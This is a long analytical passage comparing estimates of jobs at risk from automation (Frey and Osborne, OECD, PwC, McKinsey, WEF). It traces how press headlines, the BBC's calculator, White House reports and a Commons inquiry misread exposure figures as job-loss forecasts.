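Arntz and colleagues attributed the low figure to the interactive work that people do even in occupations rated highly automatable. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation and retail salespeople 92 per cent, but only 24 per cent of the clerks and 4 per cent of the salespeople could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact.

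The second example doesn't fit the argument well. If 96 per cent of salespeople work with other people, then salespeople are much alike in this respect. The example therefore suggests that the Oxford score was too high for the whole occupation, not that it hid variation between workers. The bookkeepers are better evidence of variation, since about a quarter of them work without such contact.

In a later paper, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage compared the two ways of counting on their own data. They reported that the share of US jobs at high risk fell from 38 per cent to 9 per cent once they allowed for differences within occupations. Because their occupation-based count was already only 38 per cent, those differences explain only about three quarters of the gap between 47 and 9 per cent.

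Some of the remaining fall is probably statistical. If two workers give the same survey answers, but one is in an occupation scored 0.98 and the other in an occupation scored 0.10, the model's best prediction for both is about 0.54, and a high-risk job disappears from the count. Any regression with imperfect predictors pulls extreme values towards the middle, whether or not workers within an occupation differ.

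PwC's work supports this explanation. For its 2017 report, PwC recreated the ZEW team's dataset using the same survey and Oxford scores, but chose different characteristics to predict from. It got 38 per cent for the United States. Lippolis quotes PwC's finding that "the more predictive the model", the higher the share of highly automatable jobs.

PwC's model predicted Frey and Osborne's scores. A model that predicted them perfectly would give every worker the score for their occupation and return the occupation-based total, which on the ZEW team's data was also 38 per cent. Better prediction, which PwC presented as an improvement, therefore brings the estimate closer to Oxford's without showing that Oxford's was right.

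### The OECD's second attempt

In March 2018 Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini published a new OECD estimate covering 32 countries. They used the 70 original labels instead of the 702 scores, and chose survey questions that matched Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks. They then used logistic regression to link the labels to the survey answers, estimating the model on Canadian workers and applying it to the other countries.

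The OECD's headline figure was that 14 per cent of jobs had at least a 70 per cent chance of automation. IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) put this at more than 66 million workers. Another 32 per cent of jobs had a chance between 50 and 70 per cent, according to the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018), so a threshold of 50 per cent would have raised the OECD's figure to 46 per cent.

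Osborne and Frey also noticed that, although the OECD study was known for a reassuring estimate, its median job had a 48 per cent probability of automation, which they called "quite high".

The two OECD papers give different figures for individual countries, although both used the same survey. In the 2016 paper, the share of jobs at high risk of automation was 9 per cent in the United States, about 10 per cent in Norway and nearly 11 per cent in Slovakia. In the 2018 paper, Norway had the lowest share of all 32 countries, at 6 per cent, and Slovakia the highest, at 33 per cent. Slovakia's figure tripled in two years because economists had changed the model.

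Arntz and colleagues had already warned that comparing countries was not straightforward. They found that countries that had invested more in information technology tended to have lower shares of jobs at high risk, perhaps because employers there had already automated the easy tasks. A high share could therefore mean that a country had been slow to automate.

Lippolis thought the whole approach was confused, because the Oxford group had judged occupations as O*NET describes them. Nobody had asked whether they would give the same label to a particular Canadian or American cashier with an unusual mix of duties. Their label describes the occupation, so it can't be assigned to each cashier and then explained by the differences between cashiers. This objection also applies to PwC.

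### Counting activities, then jobs

McKinsey's is the best-known estimate that does not depend on the Oxford labels, because its researchers made their own judgements about what machines could do. *A Future That Works* (Manyika, Chui and colleagues, January 2017) divided about 800 occupations into some 2,000 work activities. Kane's (2017) McKinsey slides of the same title, based on the report, listed greeting customers as one activity of retail salespeople and named capabilities that activities might need, such as fine motor skills, navigation, and social and emotional sensing.

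According to American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a think-tank briefing, McKinsey rated what each activity required across 18 capabilities, based on how people currently perform it. It then compared those requirements with technology that had already been demonstrated, even if only in a laboratory.

McKinsey's best-known result was that about half of the activities people are paid to do worldwide could be automated. This figure measures working time, like the 51 per cent in the example at the start. McKinsey's researchers also reported that technology could fully automate fewer than 5 per cent of occupations, and that machines could do at least 30 per cent of the activities in about 60 per cent of occupations. All three figures came from one set of ratings, so a journalist could have quoted them accurately to report that automation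 threatened almost no occupations, or most of them. The researchers expected half of today's activities to be automated by about 2055, give or take 20 years.

In December 2017 McKinsey moved from estimating automatable activities to estimating displaced jobs. *Jobs lost, jobs gained* estimated how much work employers would automate by 2030 if they adopted the technology slowly, at a middling pace or quickly. To turn hours into jobs, the researchers assumed proportional losses, so that automating 10 per cent of the hours in an occupation displaces 10 per cent of its jobs. They estimated that 10 million jobs would be displaced worldwide in the slowest scenario, 400 million in the middle one and 800 million in the fastest.

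Job-loss estimates depend heavily on the assumption that losses are proportional to automatable work. In the example, half of each driver's work is automatable, so the rule removes 15 of the 30 drivers. An employer could cut that many if 15 people could do the remaining tasks and customers wanted no more driving than before, but not if the remaining half of the job is being in the vehicle. Two countries with the same hours of automatable work could therefore lose very different numbers of jobs.

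McKinsey distinguished displacement from unemployment. The same report estimated that between 3 and 14 per cent of the world's workers might have to switch to a different category of occupation by 2030, but McKinsey wrote in its summary that there "may be enough work to maintain full employment to 2030 under most scenarios".

### What employers expected

The World Economic Forum based its estimate on employers' hiring plans. For *The Future of Jobs*, published in January 2016, it surveyed senior personnel and strategy executives at 371 large companies that together employed more than 13 million people. It extrapolated the companies' plans to 15 major economies and estimated that these would lose 7.1 million jobs and gain 2 million between 2015 and 2020, a net loss of 5.1 million. Two-thirds of the projected losses were in office and administrative work.

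This is a net forecast over five years, so it is not comparable with any of the exposure percentages. It also combines the effect of machines with that of every other change the executives expected, including ageing populations and a growing middle class in poorer countries. Large employers know their own plans better than an outside researcher does, but they know less about the firms they will be competing with in five years, and small firms were hardly represented.

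The table puts the main estimates side by side.

| Body | Unit counted | Source of judgement | Horizon | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 2014 | Jobs in high-risk occupations | Frey and Osborne | Two decades | 35% of UK jobs |
| Bruegel, 2014 | Jobs in high-risk occupations | Oxford scores | None of its own | 45% to over 60%, by European country |
| Bank of England (Haldane), 2015 | Jobs multiplied by probability | Oxford method | "Next few decades" | Up to 15 million UK jobs |
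| World Economic Forum, 2016 | Net change in jobs | 371 employers | 2015–2020 | 5.1 million fewer in 15 economies |
| OECD (Arntz and colleagues), 2016 | Workers above 70% | Oxford scores and worker survey | None of its own | 9% in 21 countries |
| McKinsey, January 2017 | Paid activities | McKinsey's ratings | Demonstrated technology | About half, worldwide |
| PwC, 2017 | Workers above 70% | Oxford scores and worker survey | Early 2030s | 38% of US jobs |
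| McKinsey, December 2017 | Jobs displaced | McKinsey's ratings and adoption scenarios | 2030 | 10 million to 800 million, worldwide |
| OECD (Nedelkoska and Quintini), 2018 | Workers above 70% | Oxford labels and worker survey | Current technology | 14% in 32 countries |
| PwC, 2018 | Workers above 70% | Oxford labels, simulations and worker survey | Mid-2030s | 20–25% to over 40%, by country |

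### Seven estimates from one workshop

Seven of the ten rows start from Frey and Osborne's labels or scores. They are different treatments of one opinion about what machines can do, though readers could easily take them for seven separate opinions, some gloomy and some reassuring. If Frey and Osborne misjudged accountants or cashiers, the mistake carried over into all seven reports.

The ZEW team found higher automatability in jobs that involve using fingers and hands. Coelli and Borland found the same odd pattern in the Oxford scores, so the ZEW model, which was fitted to those scores, was bound to reproduce it.

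Philipp Frey complains that writers on automation signal expertise by citing a long list of studies instead of examining a few closely. Averaging those studies would also be a mistake, because it would count the Oxford workshop seven times.

Some of the evidence for the lower figures came from other sources. Arntz and colleagues at ZEW put 12 per cent of German workers at high risk and cited two comparisons. Katharina Dengler and Britta Matthes had estimated 15 per cent of jobs by a different method in 2015, and in a representative government survey 13 per cent of German employees thought it likely or highly likely that machines would replace their job. Employees may be poor judges of robotics, and all three numbers could be wrong in the same direction, but the first two did not come from the same set of labels. Philipp Frey, however, attributes a much higher estimate of automation potential,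 around 40 per cent, to Germany's Institute for Employment Research, where Dengler and Matthes worked. That looks like an average over tasks. If so, the institute's two numbers are related in the same way as the 20 and 51 per cent in the worked example.

### Is the occupation or the task the right unit?

Most economists preferred counting tasks, because machines have usually taken over parts of jobs and workers have then shifted towards the parts that remain. The ZEW team cited research on Germany showing that earlier computerisation had changed the tasks within occupations more than it had moved people between them.

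In *Estimates of job loss due to automation miss one big factor*, Kai-Fu Lee, a technologist and investor in AI start-ups, thought that counting tasks left out a class of job losses. He gave the example of Toutiao, a Chinese news app with no editors. An analyst going through an editor's tasks would have found dozens that machines could not do, such as judging whether an article suits its readers or talking to reporters. Toutiao's founders bypassed those tasks by building a service that chose stories by algorithm and competed with newspapers that still employed editors.

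Lee accepted PwC's 38 per cent for direct replacement and added about 10 points for competition of this kind, which gave 40 to 50 per cent of US jobs technically automatable within 10 to 20 years. He did not expect unemployment to rise nearly that much. The 10 points are an investor's guess, but the objection behind them is stronger. It applies directly to McKinsey's method, which rated activities as people currently perform them, and resembles Osborne and Frey's argument that employers simplify work to suit a new machine.

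The disagreement is partly about time. In the first few years after a machine arrives, firms mostly keep their job descriptions and automate some tasks, so counting tasks is the better guide. Over twenty years, new firms can organise the work differently, so differences in what today's clerks or drivers do are a poor guide to which jobs will survive. The OECD study measured those differences in a single survey, while governments mostly wanted to know about the longer period.

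### What outsiders could check

Frey and Osborne published their labels and all 702 scores, so many others could reuse them and critics could find the faults. In their 2018 reply, Osborne and Frey asked the OECD and ZEW teams for similar openness and made two specific complaints.

Osborne and Frey's first objection was that the ZEW model used personal characteristics as well as tasks. By its logic, they wrote, a female taxi driver with a PhD is safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. The criticism is fair, because well-paid and educated people are less exposed to automation because of the jobs they tend to hold, and a machine's ability to drive a taxi does not depend on the driver's degree. Nedelkoska and Quintini left personal characteristics out, and Osborne and Frey suggested that this might explain why they got a higher figure than ZEW's 9 per cent.

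Osborne and Frey's second complaint was that the OECD attributed its low figure to differences between workers in the same occupation without showing that those differences were large enough to explain it. They asked for the distribution of exposed workers within each occupation, which would show, for example, whether truck drivers really ranged from highly exposed to barely exposed. They also suspected that two or three broad occupational groups might account for the entire 14 per cent.

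More than two years later, Frey was still waiting. "They don't show a single plot or figure on that," he told Williams (2020) in a *New Statesman* interview. Frey, who had advised the OECD, said he had raised the point with it directly. The OECD did not respond to the magazine in time for publication.

The ZEW team's answer was more concrete. The institute's web page for the 2017 article offers a download of US automation potentials by occupation, so outsiders can at least compare its figure for truck drivers with Oxford's. But an average for each occupation would not answer Frey's question of how much truck drivers differ from one another.

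Frey was harsher about McKinsey, calling its analysis "a complete black box" about which it was impossible to say anything. McKinsey replied that its reports described its methods in detail. Both were partly right. Readers of the reports can follow the steps from occupations to activities to capabilities, and can object to the rule that turns hours into jobs. But to recalculate the total, they would need the ratings of all 2,000 activities on the 18 capabilities and the reasons for those ratings, which a description of the method does not supply. By contrast, Coelli and Borland could show that the Oxford group had mislabelled accountants because they could compare the published label with a public list of accountants' tasks.

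## How did the figures reach newspapers and the public?

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk occupations, which held 47 per cent of US jobs, were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Journalists turned this into a forecast almost at once. MIT Technology Review covered the study on 12 September 2013, before the paper was online, in *Report Suggests Nearly Half of U.S. Jobs Are Vulnerable to Computerization*. Under the headline, the magazine wrote that 45 per cent of occupations "will be automated within the next 20 years".

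That line omits the paper's "potentially" and turns "perhaps a decade or two" into a deadline. It also gives a share of occupations instead of jobs, and puts it at 45 per cent instead of 47, possibly because the magazine relied on a summary of an earlier draft. The article underneath was more careful. It described the jobs as at high risk and mentioned that regulation and cheap labour would affect the pace, but readers who stopped at the second line saw a prediction without those qualifications.

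Oxford's own publicity was not much better. A week later the Oxford Martin School, the university's research institute for long-term problems, published a news item headed *Half of jobs to be lost to computerisation?* (2013). Its first sentence referred to jobs that "could be susceptible to computerisation over the next two decades", but the heading, despite its question mark, suggested they would be lost. The Kurzweil Library, a technology site, carried the same release with the same date but a milder heading, *Nearly half of US jobs could be at risk of computerization* (2013), so Oxford may have written "lost" later.

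By 25 September a headline had also dropped the question mark. Christian (2013), an education blogger, posted an extract from an article by Frey and Osborne under the title *Almost half the jobs Americans thought were safe will soon be done by robots*. In the extract itself, Frey and Osborne described 47 per cent of jobs as "at risk".

Critics of the study repeated the stronger version. In *Oops* (2022), the Washington think tank ITIF restated the estimate as the share of jobs that "would likely be eliminated" and mocked it for not coming true. Two years after he and Osborne denied that the study was a prediction, Frey told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

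### British headlines and the studies behind them

In Britain the figures usually became a number of jobs, which is easier to picture than a percentage. Deloitte's estimate of 35 per cent, published in November 2014, is an early case. Deloitte's summary already described jobs as being at high risk of "replacement", a word that suggests someone will do the replacing. On 10 November the London business newspaper City AM published Guy Bentley's article *10.8m jobs set to be replaced by robots* (Bentley, 2014). HuffPost UK's *Robots Could Eliminate 11 Million UK Jobs By 2034* used a rounder number and gave an exact year. HuffPost also wrote of a net loss of jobs, although Deloitte had expected new jobs to outweigh the losses.

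The Bank of England's figure of 15 million took a little longer to lose its qualifiers. In his November 2015 speech, Haldane put the number of "potentially automatable" jobs at up to 15 million, in a passage that ForexLive, a currency-trading news site, quoted at length. The Bank's press release on the speech used only the phrase "many millions". That evening the Independent published *Robots put 15 million UK jobs at risk, warns Bank of England* (Chu, 2015). Its first sentence dropped Haldane's "up to" and so presented his upper limit as the estimate.

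Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, repeated the number on 5 December 2016 in a Liverpool lecture, *The Spectre of Monetarism*. According to Tech Monitor, he restored "up to" and said the jobs "could be automated over time". The next day's Daily Mail headline was "Bank Chief: Robots to steal 15M of your jobs". Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, gave the verdict "That's one way of putting it" and pointed out that Carney had set no time frame. But Carney had used alarming language himself, saying in the same lecture that "every technological revolution mercilessly destroys jobs and livelihoods".

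*The Prospects for Skills and Employment in an Age of Digital Disruption* (Brown, Lloyd and Souto-Otero, 2018), by three social scientists at Cardiff University, collects more headlines. The table pairs some of them, and those above, with the closest study. The paper does not match each headline to a source, so the pairings for the Guardian and Metro are inferences from the numbers and dates.

| Date | What the press printed | What the study or speaker offered |
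|---|---|---|
| 12 Sept 2013 | MIT Technology Review: 45% of occupations "will be automated" | Frey and Osborne: "potentially automatable" |
| 10 Nov 2014 | City AM: 10.8m jobs "set to be replaced by robots" | Deloitte: 35% of UK jobs at high risk |
| 12 Nov 2015 | Independent: robots put 15 million jobs "at risk" | Haldane: "up to 15 million jobs could be at risk" |
| 6 Dec 2016 | Daily Mail: "Robots to steal 15M of your jobs" | Carney: up to 15 million "could be automated over time" |
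| 24 Mar 2017 | Guardian: over 10 million workers at high risk of "being replaced by robots within 15 years" | PwC: workers above a 70% probability by the early 2030s |
| 10 May 2017 | Metro: "40% of jobs" taken by robots by 2030 | PwC: 38% of US jobs above the same threshold |

The Guardian kept both the risk and the time horizon but changed the subject from jobs that a machine could do to workers whom robots would replace. The same change appears in nearly every row of the table, including the careful ones, and it leaves out everything between a job being technically possible to automate and a worker being dismissed. Brown and colleagues made the same slip in a paper urging caution about these numbers, where they described Deloitte's 35 per cent as jobs at high risk of "being made redundant by technology".

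They also thought that official bodies had contributed to the headlines. Besides Haldane, they quoted a House of Lords committee that wrote in 2015 of "a tsunami of technological change".

### The BBC's calculator

Because the Oxford scores were public, anyone could build a tool that looked them up. The American broadcaster NPR had one by June 2015. The trade magazine *Recruiter* covered the tool in *Will your job fall victim to computers?* (2015), which noted that recruiters were not on the list.

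The BBC put its tool *Will a robot take your job?* online on 11 September 2015. Readers typed in a job title and got the likelihood that it "could be automated within the next two decades". Frey and Osborne supplied the probabilities and worked with the BBC on the tool. The Office for National Statistics and Deloitte provided the number of people in each job and their average wages.

The scores described American occupations, so the UK analysis matched them to British job classifications. The BBC explained in a note that this meant merging some American occupations and giving each merged group a weighted average. If a British category combined one occupation scored 0.9 with an equally large one scored 0.1, everyone in it would see 50 per cent, which describes neither occupation. The BBC also said that jobs showing the same figure could rank differently because the data went to more than one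 decimal place, which is a lot of precision for scores based on 70 yes-or-no judgements.

HR Magazine ranked telephone salespeople, typists and legal secretaries as the most likely to be automated, with likelihoods between 97.6 and 99 per cent, and listed hotel managers, publicans and education advisers among the safest. It said the tool gave the chance of a robot taking over a job "by 2035". A typist who read 98 per cent beside "within the next two decades" could reasonably take it as a personal forecast.

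The University of Oxford later reported 1.3 million views on the first day and 2 million within a week. The figures come from its case study for the national assessment of university research, *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects of automation*, which cites an email from a BBC colleague. Such case studies are meant to show that research had an effect outside the university, but there is no particular reason to doubt the counts, which are of views rather than people. Interest fell quickly, with the other six days together bringing about 700,000 views, a little over half of the first day's total. About 200,000 of the first day's views came through social media, which suggests that people were sharing their own results.

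The BBC ran a series around the tool, and one article in it, *Intelligent Machines*, was headlined "The jobs robots will steal first". It opened with the question of whether a robot could do the reader's job better, and the answer "probably - yes". Later, it was more sceptical. Kristian Hammond, chief scientist at a company that sold news-writing software, had predicted that machines would write 90 per cent of news within 15 years, but told the BBC that this did not mean 90 per cent of journalists' jobs would go. The BBC also tried drinks made by a robot bartender on a cruise ship and preferred those made by a human.

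Other outlets shared the tool less carefully. Business Insider's *This terrifying tool shows you whether or not robots will take your job* (2015) presented a probability as a yes-or-no answer. Boing Boing (2017) publicised a separate website with the same 702 scores. The website's makers thought it "easy to see" how the American results might apply all over the world.

Deloitte counted the BBC's "widget" among its successes. In *Stories of our impact*, the firm described its 35 per cent figure as something "we forecast", and recalled that clients kept asking how realistic it was and how they should adapt. Deloitte saw a "clear gap in the market" and produced a series of reports, which won a 2017 consultancy industry award for thought leadership and became the basis of a workforce-planning product. This does not make the estimate wrong, but a firm that sold advice on automation had supplied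 part of the data for the public broadcaster's most personal piece of journalism on the subject.

### London's own number

Researchers can easily turn a national percentage into a local one by counting the people who hold each job in a town or parliamentary constituency. This gives each place its own figure and rank, which gives a local newspaper a story that the national total does not. But like the comparisons between countries, the ranking reflects only the mix of occupations, not local employers' plans.

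Deloitte's 2014 study found that jobs in London were at less risk of automation than jobs in the country as a whole. A smaller share were at high risk, and 51 per cent were at low or no risk, against 40 per cent nationally, according to the summary on Future of Work Hub. Bentley's article in City AM focused on low-paid jobs, which were about eight times as likely as high-paid ones to be lost in London and five times as likely nationally. Bentley concluded that things looked "even bleaker for the low-paid" in the capital.

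A higher ratio in London does not mean that low-paid workers there face more risk than low-paid workers elsewhere. If 40 per cent of low-paid jobs were at high risk both in London and nationally, but only 5 per cent of high-paid jobs were at risk in London against 8 per cent nationally, the ratio would be eight in London and five nationally. The difference would come entirely from the lower risk to high-paid jobs in London.

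### Journalists who compared the numbers

By early 2018 journalists were writing about the sheer number of forecasts. MIT Technology Review, which had printed the words "will be automated" in 2013, put 18 predictions into one table in *Every study we could find on what automation will do to jobs* (2018) and concluded that "we have no idea how many jobs will actually be lost". Quartz ranked American forecasts from most pessimistic to most optimistic and explained how they were made. It reported, for example, that the research firm Forrester had assumed one new job for every 15 lost, based on a survey of entrepreneurs.

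These comparisons were a useful corrective, but the magazine repeated the error it was mocking. The title of its table referred to jobs that automation "will create and destroy", though several rows were exposure estimates. For these, it multiplied percentages by the size of the workforce, so PwC's 38 per cent became 58,164,320 American jobs by 2030. McKinsey's entry started at 400 million jobs and left out the 10 million in its slowest scenario. Frey and Osborne asked the magazine to remove their study because it did not estimate job losses or give a timescale, and the editors agreed. The Bank of England's figures of 15 million and 80 million stayed in, dated 2035, although Haldane had derived them with the Oxford method and given no year.

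The conclusion was also a little too pessimistic about what anyone could know. Much of the disagreement in the table arises because some figures measure exposure, some displacement and some net job change. MIT Technology Review did better with a later PwC forecast for Britain, of about 7 million jobs lost and 7.2 million gained by 2037. It told readers that the difference was negligible given the uncertainties and that they should take such results "with a big grain of salt".

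### Who told which story

A study of the Belgian press gives a better idea of ordinary coverage than headlines collected to make a point, which tend to be the most dramatic ones. In *Imagining the (Distant) Future of Work*, Dries, Luyckx and Rogiers gathered all 485 print articles on the future of work that they found from 2015 to 2021. They coded each article for its time horizon, whether it presented a development as good or bad and as likely or unlikely, and whose views it featured. They found seven narratives, usually several in the same article. The table lists them from most to least common.

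| Story | What it foresees | Typical treatment | Most frequent voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataism | Algorithms and data run society | Bad and likely | Technologists |
| Exterminism | The rich hoard resources as the planet fails | Bad and likely | Authors and journalists |
| Reskilling | Workers must keep retraining | Good and likely | Economists |
| Augmentation | People and machines work together | Good and likely | Technologists |
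| Singularity | AI surpasses human intelligence | Bad but unlikely | Technologists |
| Job destruction | Mass unemployment | Bad but unlikely | Economists |
| Less work | Shorter hours, perhaps a basic income | Good but unlikely | Economists |

Job destruction ranks sixth, which is surprising given the fame of the 47 per cent figure. Even so, Dries and colleagues found that whether a speaker believed in it was the best way to tell the camps apart. They also found that nearly everyone who discussed it cited Frey and Osborne, either as fact or as something to refute. By then the study had been reduced to one sentence about 47 per cent of jobs being at high risk within 10 to 20 years.

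Most of the economists who dominated this part of the debate did not believe the story. Fons Leroy, head of the Flemish employment service, told the magazine Humo in 2018 that the American studies had confused tasks with jobs. In the same magazine that year, the historian Philipp Blom asked what alternative there was to a basic income "in a society with 40 or 50 percent unemployment". Blom did not name a source for that range. It is close to the Oxford figure, but it describes people out of work rather than jobs that machines could do.

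Technologists were the main voice in 38 per cent of the 485 articles, authors and journalists in 27 per cent and economists in 20 per cent. Policymakers were the main voice in only 41 articles. Others criticised them for lacking vision or getting in the way, and journalists seldom interviewed them.

### Did readers believe it?

Dries and colleagues also surveyed 570 people from the groups they had identified in the press, plus a group of engaged citizens. Every group rated reskilling and augmentation as the most believable stories. Job destruction was among the three least believed, and the respondents were on the whole more optimistic than the newspaper coverage.

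American surveys point to a similar gap between general alarm and personal worry. American Action Forum traced "widespread fear" of automation to the Oxford study and its successors, but said surveys showed that most people were not convinced they would lose their own jobs. The studies' role in causing that fear is hard to establish. People worried about machines long before 2013, and neither a survey nor two million visits to a BBC page can show how much a headline changed readers' existing views. That would take an experiment that showed the figure to some people, chosen at random, and not to others.

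In the Belgian survey, authors and journalists believed in job destruction more than the other groups did. They also scored highest on distrust of humanity and were gloomier about the future. Perhaps reading and writing about the 47 per cent estimate made them pessimistic, or perhaps pessimists are drawn to the subject. Dries and colleagues favour personality and professional background as the explanation. They sum up their findings as "we can predict your prediction", but their statistics support a weaker claim. The differences between the groups are statistically significant, but by the usual conversion of the test results, a person's group accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in belief in job destruction and about 8 per cent of the variation in belief in reskilling.

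## How did the figures enter American and British government documents?

White House economists used the scores behind the Oxford estimates in their own analysis, while British committees and reviewers mostly cited the totals. It is much harder to find policies that officials adopted or enlarged because of the estimates, even in the documents that Oxford put forward as proof of its influence.

### White House economists match scores to wages

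The American calculation is in *Technology and Innovation*, a chapter of the Economic Report of the President, the Council of Economic Advisers' annual report to Congress, published on 22 February 2016. The Council wrote that most economists thought robots were unlikely to cause mass unemployment, but it was more concerned about how quickly jobs might disappear. If an invention made half of all jobs obsolete within a year, the economy might need decades to return to full employment, whereas large-scale unemployment was much less likely if the change took many decades.

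The Council then matched each occupation's Oxford score with its median hourly wage in 2010 and sorted the occupations into three wage bands. The median score was 0.83 for occupations paying less than $20 an hour, 0.31 for those paying $20 to $40, and 0.04 for those paying more. The Council concluded that the data "demonstrate the need for a robust training and education agenda".

The calculation supports that conclusion less strongly than "demonstrate" implies. Better-paid jobs tend to be rated safer in the Oxford scores partly because the model rates jobs as safe when they need creativity and social skill, which employers often pay more for. The scores also can't show whether a training course would move a cashier into a safer job.

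The next two policies the Council named were also older than the analysis. President Obama had signed the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act in July 2014, and the administration had launched TechHire, a scheme to train young people for technology jobs, in March 2015. The Washington Examiner's *White House* (2016) quotes Jason Furman, the Council's chairman, telling reporters that automation was "another example" of why investment in education mattered. The Oxford scores seem to have given the administration one more argument for spending it already wanted.

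The Council described the scores in the chapter as probabilities that an occupation would be "automated into obsolescence". Slides on a National Academies website, which use the Council's calculations, use the more cautious label "subjective, forward-looking measure". The slides also list low reliance on manual dexterity as a feature of jobs that are easy to automate, but the Oxford scores show the reverse.

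### How a median became a share of jobs

A median of 0.83 means that half the occupations in the lowest wage band scored 0.83 or more and half scored 0.83 or less. It is not the share of jobs at high risk. If the band held five occupations of equal size, with scores of 0.10, 0.50, 0.83, 0.90 and 0.95, three of the five would be above the 0.7 threshold, so 60 per cent of the jobs would be at high risk. If the two lowest scores were both 0.75, the median would still be 0.83, but all of the jobs would be at high risk. The Council also did not say whether it gave larger occupations more weight, so half of the occupations may not employ half of the workers.

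Reporters presented the median for each wage band as an individual worker's risk. The Washington Examiner said there was an 83 per cent chance that robots would take over low-wage workers' jobs. HuffPost's *White House Predicts Robots May Take Over Many Jobs* said White House economists forecast an 83 per cent chance that these workers "will lose their jobs to robots". CIO's *U.S. sees robots taking well-paying jobs* kept the statistical term but misapplied it, telling people in the middle wage band that there was "a median probability of 31%" that their own job would be automated. All three at least treated the medians as probabilities.

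In December, the White House restated the figures as shares of jobs. In the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a team from the Council and four other offices wrote that 83 per cent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour "would come under pressure from automation", compared with 31 per cent and 4 per cent in the higher pay bands. The accompanying chart is titled "Share of Jobs with High Probability of Automation", but its vertical axis is labelled "Median Probability of Automation, Percent".

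The chart's axis is right, but the title and the sentence are wrong because the team had not calculated a share of jobs. The three bars are February's medians multiplied by 100, with the same sources underneath.

A second chart, based on the OECD study by Arntz and colleagues, may explain the mistake. This chart does show shares of workers, with 44 per cent of American workers without a high school degree in highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 per cent of those with a bachelor's degree. The drafter may have given the two charts matching titles without noticing that they measured different things.

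The error leaves the order of the wage bands unchanged, so it does not undermine what the White House mainly wanted to show, that low-paid workers were more exposed. But "83 per cent of jobs" sounds like an actual count, although the true share above the threshold could be anywhere from about half of the occupations in the band to nearly all of them.

### From 9 to 47 per cent

In a speech at New York University in July 2016, Furman said his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough" of it. He was one of five officials who signed the December report, and the first of its three strategies was to invest in and develop AI. The other two were to educate and train Americans for future jobs, and to help workers through the change.

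The team improved on February's analysis in one respect, by giving a low estimate as well as a high one. It wrote that researchers' estimates of the share of jobs threatened over the next decade or two "range from 9 to 47 percent". Both figures rest on the same Oxford judgements about machines, so the range does not reflect a spread of expert opinion on that question.

Some of the details also changed on the way into the report:

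- The team applied "the next decade or two" to both figures, though Arntz and colleagues had set no time horizon.
- It wrote that Frey and Osborne had asked a panel of AI experts how likely machines were to replace each occupation. The Oxford group had given yes-or-no answers for 70 occupations.
- Ten pages later, 47 per cent of jobs had become "almost 50 percent of occupations".

To put the range in context, the team noted that shrinking and closing businesses destroy about 6 per cent of American jobs every three months, and that other businesses usually create slightly more. Spread evenly over twenty years, a loss of 47 per cent comes to about 0.6 per cent a quarter, a tenth of that rate. Over ten years it would be a fifth. The comparison shows that 47 per cent need not mean mass unemployment, but it is a little too reassuring. A waiter whose restaurant closes can look for the same job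 at another, but if machines take over waiting at tables, the whole occupation shrinks at once. The team acknowledged that much would depend on how fast the losses came and how concentrated they were.

The range of estimates mattered little to most of the recommendations. The team wrote that "most of these strategies would be important regardless of AI-driven automation". Its best evidence for helping displaced workers was that Americans who had lost their jobs in the past, for example when a plant closed, still earned at least 10 per cent less ten or more years later. That evidence applies equally whether the estimate is 9 per cent or 47 per cent. The size of the estimate mattered only to the team's advice to take stronger measures, such as job creation, if AI displaced "a significant proportion" of Americans, and the team did not say what proportion would count.

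It also warned that "it is not possible to make specific predictions", although it had said earlier that some were possible, such as that drivers would feel the effects before housecleaners. It had made a separate estimate for driving jobs, occupation by occupation, without the Oxford scores.

Conservative critics had criticized the February figures on different grounds. Under the subheading "Guesses In, Garbage Out", The Daily Signal's *The Truth About Low-Wage Jobs and Robots* called the Oxford paper interesting but speculative and pointed to its 70 hand-picked occupations. The article's writer expected automation to change some of the tasks in most jobs, as it had for three centuries.

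### The next administration

The December report came out on the 20th, a month before Donald Trump took office. In March 2017 Steven Mnuchin, the new Treasury secretary, told Axios that the loss of American jobs to AI was "not even on our radar screen" and might be 50 or 100 years away. The Obama administration had treated automation as a reason to prepare, and no new estimate had come out to justify the change.

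Worker training remained a policy goal after the change of view. One aim of Trump's executive order on AI, signed in February 2019, was to prepare American workers for the jobs of the future. The order did not cite an estimate of how many jobs were at risk.

### A missing statement and a Commons inquiry

Britain's House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had been asking government departments for short statements of the evidence behind their policies. The government could not produce one for AI, so the committee opened an inquiry in March 2016. It asked first about the effect of robotics and AI on jobs and skills, and then about economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical questions. It received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses.

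On 28 June the committee questioned Michael Osborne and Angus Knowles-Cutler, a senior partner at Deloitte, on the same panel. The transcript, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), shows how much the 35 per cent figure depended on who presented it. Knowles-Cutler began with good news. Deloitte had looked at about 360 types of job and concluded that technology had destroyed about 800,000 British jobs in 15 years and created 3.5 million, which paid on average £10,000 a year more. Knowles-Cutler then turned to the future, calling it "difficult territory", and said that about 35 per cent of jobs could be automated in 10 to 20 years "purely from a technology point of view". That estimate left out social and political resistance, the difficulty of installing the machines, and whether they would cost less than people.

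Asked whether this was too optimistic, Osborne said no, but he worried that the new jobs would pay less than the old ones. A truck driver who lost work to a self-driving vehicle might end up in a service job on much lower wages. The two witnesses had worked on the estimate together, so although the MPs heard two views of its consequences, they heard no independent view of whether it was right.

Osborne also gave the committee an example that is hard to reconcile with the 2013 method. Word-processing software eliminated the job of the 1950s typist, even though it could not make coffee or chat with colleagues as typists could. By this example, the Oxford rule that machines must be able to do every task in a job was too strict.

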